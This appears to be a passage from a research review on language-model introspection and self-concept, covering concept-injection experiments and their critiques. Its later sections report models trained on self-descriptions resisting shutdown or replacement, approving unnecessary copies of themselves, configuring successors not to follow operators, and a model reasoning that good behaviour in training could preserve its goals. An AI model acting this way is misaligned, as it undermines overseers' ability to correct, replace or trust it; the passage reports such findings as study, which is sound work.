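The best-known evidence that models can report on their internal states comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published online in 2025). Lindsey used a technique called *concept injection*. For example, he recorded a model's internal activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on ordinary text to get a pattern for "all caps". He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its internal activity, and asked whether it noticed anything.

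Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. They reported the injection before the concept had affected their writing, so they couldn't have inferred it from their own text. Lindsey also tested Claude Sonnet 4, 3.7, 3.5 and 3, Haiku 3.5 and 3, and Opus 3, which generally did worse. He stresses that the ability is highly unreliable.

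The injected pattern isn't in the prompt, so the experiment tests access to something internal, but it is less clear exactly what the models detect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that "someone altered my activity" and "something is unusual" were true on the same trials. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept.

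Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When Singh and colleagues let them choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed the harder test. Singh and colleagues couldn't run that test on Lindsey's Claude models, so those might pass.

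*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reached a compatible conclusion with two larger models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. At the best setting for detection, Qwen detected an injection in 54% of the trials with coherent answers, but it named the right concept in no more than 14% at any layer. About three-quarters of its specific wrong guesses were "apple". Qwen seems to have really detected a disturbance and then guessed what caused it.

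Other apparent successes don't require internal access. In one earlier experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a sentence and then judge whether their *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when told to write a crazy sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one. A model judged its own temperature no more accurately than other models did. Song and colleagues argue that a report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any judgment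 an outsider could make with the same amount of computation or less.

None of these experiments has a model predict its own behavior. Lindsey's closest one concerns text already in the model's reply. He inserted the word "bread" into a reply where it made no sense, and the model afterward called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intended. So the model seems to check its output against a stored intention, as Llama did in the experiment with haggis. Such an intention could help a model predict its next few words, but it isn't evidence that the model can predict its behavior in a new situation. The studies by Binder and by Blandfort and Pawar address that question much more directly.

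### Self-descriptions that change choices

In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, training a model to describe its behavior changed that behavior as a side effect. Training on a description that doesn't mention behavior can have an even larger effect. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on different answers to what "I" refers to when a language model uses it. The models were gpt-oss-120b, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it.

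One version of each model learned that it is its weights and ends when no copy of them exists. Other versions learned that they are one running process, a whole family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 short dialogues. Hao and Ho removed anything from them that stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgment, so nothing in the dialogues implied that ending would be bad.

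They then gave the models hypothetical choices. In one, a maintainer proposed to permanently end one of these things while leaving the others alone. In another, the maintainer proposed to shut the model down and give its work to either an identical deployment or an unrelated one. The figures are averages over the five models:

| What the model learned that it is | Change in how often it rejects ending that thing | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement |
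|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | – | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | +45 points | 74% | 18% |
| One running process | +52 points | 11% | 5% |
| A model family | +27 points | 74% | 28% |
| A goal | +8 points | 95% | 52% |
| A set of preferences | +24 points | 84% | 13% |

Most of the models became more willing to let maintainers end things they had not learned to identify with, so the training did not simply make them more resistant to change. A model that had learned to identify with its weights usually accepted shutdown if an identical copy would survive. The four versions that had learned to identify with something that can exist in several places approved making an unnecessary copy of their own deployment 42% to 53% of the time, compared with 15% without the training.

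The training also affected how models configured a more capable successor. Models without the training made the successor follow the human operator in 96% of cases. Models that had learned to identify with a family, a goal or a set of preferences did this in only 41% to 46% of cases, and trained the successor as a continuation of themselves about as often.

The dialogues defined what would count as the model's end, but the idea of avoiding it presumably came from the models' earlier training. A developer who wants a model to describe itself accurately therefore can't assume that the description won't change its choices. But the models only answered multiple-choice questions about scenarios, without tools or any real ability to copy themselves, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. They also didn't ask the models to predict their choices, so the study shows that a self-description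 can shape a model's policy, but not that it helps the model predict that policy.

A model may also take into account that training will change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, describes an example. In ordinary tests that mentioned neither training nor future models, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its output might become training data, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. This resembles the sophisticated chooser's forecast of a later self, except that the present action may also change the later self's inclinations.

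In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that its goals survive. Højmark and Newman think the habit most likely developed from reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3's forecasts aren't necessarily accurate. It would have to predict both its own action and how training would respond to that action.
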